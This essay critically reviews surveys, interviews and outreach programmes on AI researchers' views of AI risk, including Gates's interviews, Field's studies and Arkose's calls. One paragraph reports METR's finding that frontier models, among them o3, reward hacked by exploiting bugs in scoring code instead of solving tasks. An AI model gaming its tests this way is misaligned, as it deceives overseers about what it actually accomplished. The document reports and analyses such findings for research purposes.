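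AI Impacts has done more than anyone else to address non-response. It paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was still sceptical, because researchers unconcerned about risk may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts' best reply is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar outcome. This makes it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result, but it doesn't show what the other 85% think. If 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

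### Interviews about AI that builds AI

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about AI systems automating AI research, which could lead each generation of AI to build a better one. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, a much higher proportion than Gates had. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

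This doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers would say the same, because most of the participants had a professional interest in the subject before they were asked how important it was. Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight from conference workshops on subjects like self-improving models. The other ten came through personal contacts, some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and through recommendations from earlier participants. Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who would disagree, and they don't claim to have found a consensus.

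Field also devised the categories and coded the interviews alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. For the questions in the charts, including how seriously participants took the risk, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the transcripts one at a time and could answer "unsure". This treats every transcript alike, but it doesn't settle what should count as holding a view. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve the most capable systems for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal. The two figures may use different definitions, but a reader could easily quote either.

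The most useful finding is a divide between academics and researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, whereas one PhD student said that raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants suggested that people in the companies see progress at first hand, but also that the companies have investors to impress and that academics who believe in fast progress may leave to join them.

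Gates found no such divide. About 44% of the academics accepted both arguments, and industry researchers were only slightly less likely to do so. But Gates counted researchers at any company as industry, while Field and colleagues' sample included 11 current or former researchers from five leading labs. If the divide is real, Gates's sample, which was two-thirds purely academic, is weak evidence of what the people building the most advanced systems believe. A real divide would also be a reason to doubt what academics say when their names are attached.

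### What has changed since 2022

Even a perfect survey from February 2022 would be a poor guide to opinion now. The predicted dates became outdated fastest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. AI Impacts' survey a year earlier gave 2060. Gates's interviewees were mostly judging GPT-3 when they said they couldn't see current progress leading to AGI. Only two of Field's 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, though Field and colleagues had chosen people who knew the subject.

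Some interviewees told Gates they would need examples of the danger in existing systems before working on it. Such examples now exist. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that some models got high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, whether this behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it answered no.

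The cheating METR found supports the first half of the alignment argument, that AI systems won't do exactly what people intended, but not the second half, that this is dangerous. Researchers who expected developers to catch problems by testing could find this somewhat reassuring, since METR found the cheating in tests. Cheating on a task is also different from resisting shutdown, so a researcher who rejected the instrumental incentives argument in 2022 could reasonably still reject it.

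Researchers' views on what to do about AI risk may also have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Gates did not ask a standard question about this, so it is unknown how many of the 97 researchers would have agreed.

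### Reasons don't need a representative sample

The percentages are weak evidence of what AI researchers believe, but the reasons people gave are still useful. If a researcher objects that humans are misaligned too and society copes, anyone arguing for AI safety needs an answer, whether 2% or 40% of the field would raise the same objection. Misunderstandings are also worth knowing about, however common they are. Some people took "safety" to mean the reliability of present systems, and some took alignment to mean ethics in general. Gates came to suspect that people asked about working on alignment had heard a question about whether they were free to start a new project close to their existing research, a misreading that a multiple-choice survey would not have revealed.

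The list of reasons is also likely to be fairly complete, at least for the sort of person who took part. An objection that one in twenty such people would raise has less than a 1% chance of being absent from all 97 interviews, though the chance rises to 38% for an objection that one in a hundred would raise. The bigger gap is the objections of people who would never have agreed to an interview. Thomas Dietterich turned down AI Impacts' survey because he rejected its premises, and researchers who felt the same way about Gates's hour-long Zoom interviews are missing from the transcripts.

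## Do the interviews change researchers' minds or their work?

On 29 July 2022, about five months after the interviews, Gates emailed three yes-or-no questions to the 86 people in the academic study. The first was whether Gates could publish the transcript. The others were "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?" After reminders, 82 people (95%) replied. Forty-two of them (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) a new action. If the other four had replied, the share reporting a lasting effect would be between 49% and 53%.

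Gates had also asked some people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 whose answers were recorded, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. Gates acknowledged that 41% is too high. Gates mostly asked the question in later interviews, and tended to skip it with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the figure would be 25%.

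People who said during the interview that they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions). Unlike most of the correlations in this project, this one remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Gates suggested using the interview question as a quick check on whether a conversation had made a difference. That seems reasonable, but each person gave both answers to the same interviewer, and someone inclined to be polite would say yes twice. Seven of the 19 people who said they had not changed their mind also reported a lasting effect later, so for some people a "lasting effect" was probably something less than a change of mind.

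### What a "yes" could mean

Nobody knows how many of the 42 would have changed their beliefs without the interview, because the project had no control group. DALL-E 2 and other striking models came out between the interviews and the follow-up. The question was specifically about the interview, but people may not have known what had changed their minds.

It also invited a demand effect. The person asking interviewees whether the conversation had affected them had also argued that AI posed a risk and paid them for their time, and saying yes was easy.

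Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had changed, so a researcher who had raised objections in the interview and become more sure of them could truthfully answer yes. Gates also didn't ask what the new actions were, though some people added comments. Those who answered no to the question about actions mentioned things like projects and decisions, so they at least seem to have understood "action" as something fairly substantial.

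If the interviews worked by convincing people, those who accepted the arguments should report more effects than those who didn't. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Answer during the interview | Replied | Lasting effect | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 21 (45%) | 9 (19%) |
| Everyone else | 35 | 21 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Accepted the instrumental incentives argument | 46 | 25 (54%) | 5 (11%) |
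| Everyone else | 36 | 17 (47%) | 7 (19%) |

Gates concluded that neither sympathy for the arguments nor the date someone expected AGI predicted whether the interview would have an effect. People who had accepted the alignment argument reported lasting effects less often than the rest, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in six, and it reverses for the second argument. The pattern for new actions also reverses. If the gap is real, the unconvinced may have found the discussion interesting, or it may have hardened their views.

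The most awkward result is that none of the people who had shown interest in alignment research reported a new action. There were 13 of them, and 11 answered the question. At the overall rate of 15%, there is about an 18% chance of getting no yeses from 11 people, so this could easily be bad luck. But among the people who had told Gates they wouldn't work on alignment, 7 of the 28 who replied (25%) reported a new action. At that rate the chance is only about 4%, though the 25% is uncertain because it rests on seven people.

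The other five people who acted had no recorded answer about working on alignment. Almost none of the 12 had heard of AI alignment before the interview, so the interview may have made the most practical difference to newcomers. Gates speculated that a new action could be something like involving a colleague, which wouldn't require people to change their own research. Saying "I'd be interested" to Gates was not a sign that a person would later act.

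### Does argument move experts in more controlled settings?

Field (2025) came closest to a controlled test in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field based the statements on common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. Each participant then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about AI or other technology. The fourth, a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, was the control.

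Eighty-seven people continued past the reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and people responded much the same way to a vivid near-future scenario as to the Wired article. Field thinks this resistance reflects two coherent worldviews, with AI as a controllable tool in one and an uncontrollable agent in the other. That may be right, but with only about 22 people per text, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and readers had no one to answer their objections, as Gates's interviewees did.

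Field measured agreement with statements, whereas *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts and gave people far longer to argue. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and, according to Hadshar, included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, neither group materially changed the other's views. This study also had no control group, but one is hardly needed to show that views changed little.

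This doesn't necessarily contradict Gates's 51%. Tournament participants had explicit forecasts to defend, while most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment. Someone can also report a lasting effect on their beliefs without changing any estimate.

The survey at the Harvard event, a talk by MIRI president Nate Soares, gives some support to the idea that newcomers are easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people estimated the risk before and after the talk, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. But the study had no control group, Soares co-wrote it, and the audience gave their second estimates right after hearing his case. Some people may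 also have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, as noted in the paper.

Even an irrelevant argument can seem to persuade people. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after reading one of 11 arguments. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from bottom for raising their estimates. The real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3%. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and it covered the general public, so it tells us little about researchers. But if people find an argument about music compelling as a case for catastrophe, it's hard to know how much to trust researchers' reports that an interview affected them.

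### What to say to researchers, and what to send them

Gates's main lesson for outreach was to offer concrete technical problems close to a researcher's own work, instead of general philosophical ideas. Most researchers can't abandon their research programme, but some could add a project to it. Other lessons included talking one to one and starting with when AGI might arrive, since people who think it never will rarely worry about its dangers. Many interviewees assumed that companies, governments or somebody else was handling the problem, so it might help to tell researchers how small the safety field is.

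The advice about concrete problems fits what interviewees said they needed, but nobody tested whether giving them such problems would have led them to act. People's timelines didn't predict the interview's later effects, which weakens the case for starting with timelines. Gates had no other format to compare with the one-to-one conversation.

Gates also tried to find out which introductions to AI safety researchers like. Gates (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, describes a small pilot study with Collin Burns. About 28 randomly selected authors from three major machine learning conferences read or watched eight pieces. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The overall order was:

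1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI"
2. Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI"
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns"
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment"
7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
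8. Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI"

The researchers preferred technical pieces written for AI researchers, usually by other AI researchers. They complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more empirical evidence. The three pieces they liked least were popular among effective altruists, so what people in AI safety find convincing may be a poor guide to what convinces others.

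The exact order means less than the gap between top and bottom. Steinhardt's average for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and one reader calculated that a difference that large would arise by chance 29% of the time. That calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, though a test comparing each person's two ratings would have been more suitable. Everyone read the pieces in the same order and could see who wrote them, and Gates agreed that the authors' status probably affected the ratings. They probably also knew that Gates, who had yet to pay them, had given one of the talks. Gates replied that the participants had seemed happy to criticise it.

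A bigger problem is that people can like a piece without being persuaded by it. Commenters on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and continue their career as before. Gates and Burns didn't ask whether the pieces had changed anyone's mind. Field's experiment also used Russell's essay. Participants found it the most convincing of the four texts, but it had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

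### Arkose's 311 calls

Gates later founded Arkose, which kept the conversations but used them openly to bring people into AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of these people had only one. The caller introduced the risks, then discussed jobs, funding, and research directions related to the person's expertise, which was close to what Gates had recommended. Arkose could then introduce people to one of 41 safety experts, and 114 people set goals for a later check-in.

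Arkose's headline result was that 78% of these professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but only 52% filled in the feedback form. About 126 of the roughly 162 who did so reported an acceleration, which is 41% of everyone who had a call. If everyone who didn't fill in the form had also benefited, the figure would be 89%. The truth is probably closer to 41%, because people who got nothing out of a call have less reason to fill in a form. At Arkose's estimate of roughly $1,000 per call, the calls cost about $2,500 for each person who reported an acceleration.

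Most of the accelerations were modest. When Arkose had made 223 calls and received 115 forms, the most common answer was one to three months, which 42 people gave. Three people said their direction had changed too much to put a number on. Twelve people had filled in a follow-up form six months after their call. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. These answers are much more useful than Gates's "new action", but there are very few of them. When a reader later asked about career changes and published research, Arkose said privacy made it hard to share specific successes.

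Some of the people Arkose spoke to were already moving into AI safety. Arkose reached 179 of the 311 by emailing conference authors, and others came through AI safety programmes and career advisers. It judged that 46% of the people it reached by email had no prior knowledge of AI safety. The results don't seem to have depended on Gates. Victoria Brook later took over the calls, and 76% of those who gave feedback on her calls reported an acceleration, compared with 79% for Gates.

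In May 2025 Arkose (2025) appealed for the $200,000 it needed to run for another year. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard for funding, but it didn't get the money, and closed. Over the previous year it had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no feedback. Without knowing the funders' reasons, we can't infer from the closure whether the calls worked.

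### Can outreach put researchers off?

When a reader asked why funders hadn't been keener, Arkose guessed that funders might have worried that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. People had raised the same worry about Kruel's letters more than a decade earlier. One LessWrong reader called the letters a crankish-sounding list of absurd claims, and could hardly imagine a better way to prejudice researchers against the subject. Kruel replied that the questions had improved with feedback, and that nobody could ask a lot of researchers about this topic without sounding a bit wacky.

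Gates's 95% reply rate is the best evidence that the interviews did little harm. People who resented the conversation could have ignored the email, and most of those who replied let Gates publish their transcripts. But the request to publish gave people a reason to reply whatever they thought of the interview. Arkose acknowledged that some people found its calls "actively unhelpful". It thought such cases were rare, but didn't publish a number.

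None of this covers the people who never replied to the first email, and nobody has asked them whether it put them off. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week and 2.3% responded, so about 42 people didn't respond for every one who did. If a clumsy email puts researchers off, most of the damage would be among the people who didn't respond.

### Studying people while recruiting them

Gates's interviewees agreed to take part in a study of their views. They then heard a case for AI risk, and some were in effect being asked whether they might take up a new line of research. Someone who had known this in advance might have refused or listened more warily. A researcher who wants to recruit participants as well as study them should arguably tell them so beforehand.

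There are decent answers to this criticism. A university ethics board oversaw most of the interviews, and mentioning AI safety in the recruitment email might have biased the sample. The reply rate to the follow-up also suggests that few participants felt tricked, though they could have been happy with the conversation without having known its purpose.

Telling people earlier might not have made the arguments less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Participants' belief fell by about nine points even when researchers warned them that the AI would try to persuade them, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Researchers discussing their own field with a human advocate may react differently. Still, Gates could have asked for people's unprompted views first, then explained the second purpose before starting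 to argue. This would have kept AI safety out of the recruitment email while letting interviewees know they were arguing with an advocate.

Choosing arguments because they persuade raises a related problem. One commenter on the readings study suggested starting with uncontroversial material and letting researchers reach the harder conclusions later. Another found this alarming because the technique works just as well for false claims. The first replied that it would be fine for people who dismiss AI risk to do the same, and that getting someone to think about a topic is more honest than pushing them straight to a conclusion.

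Admitting an argument's weak points can also make it less persuasive. In the first round of its public poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimate of the danger as raised it. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. In an interview, at least, the researcher can bring them up even if the interviewer doesn't.
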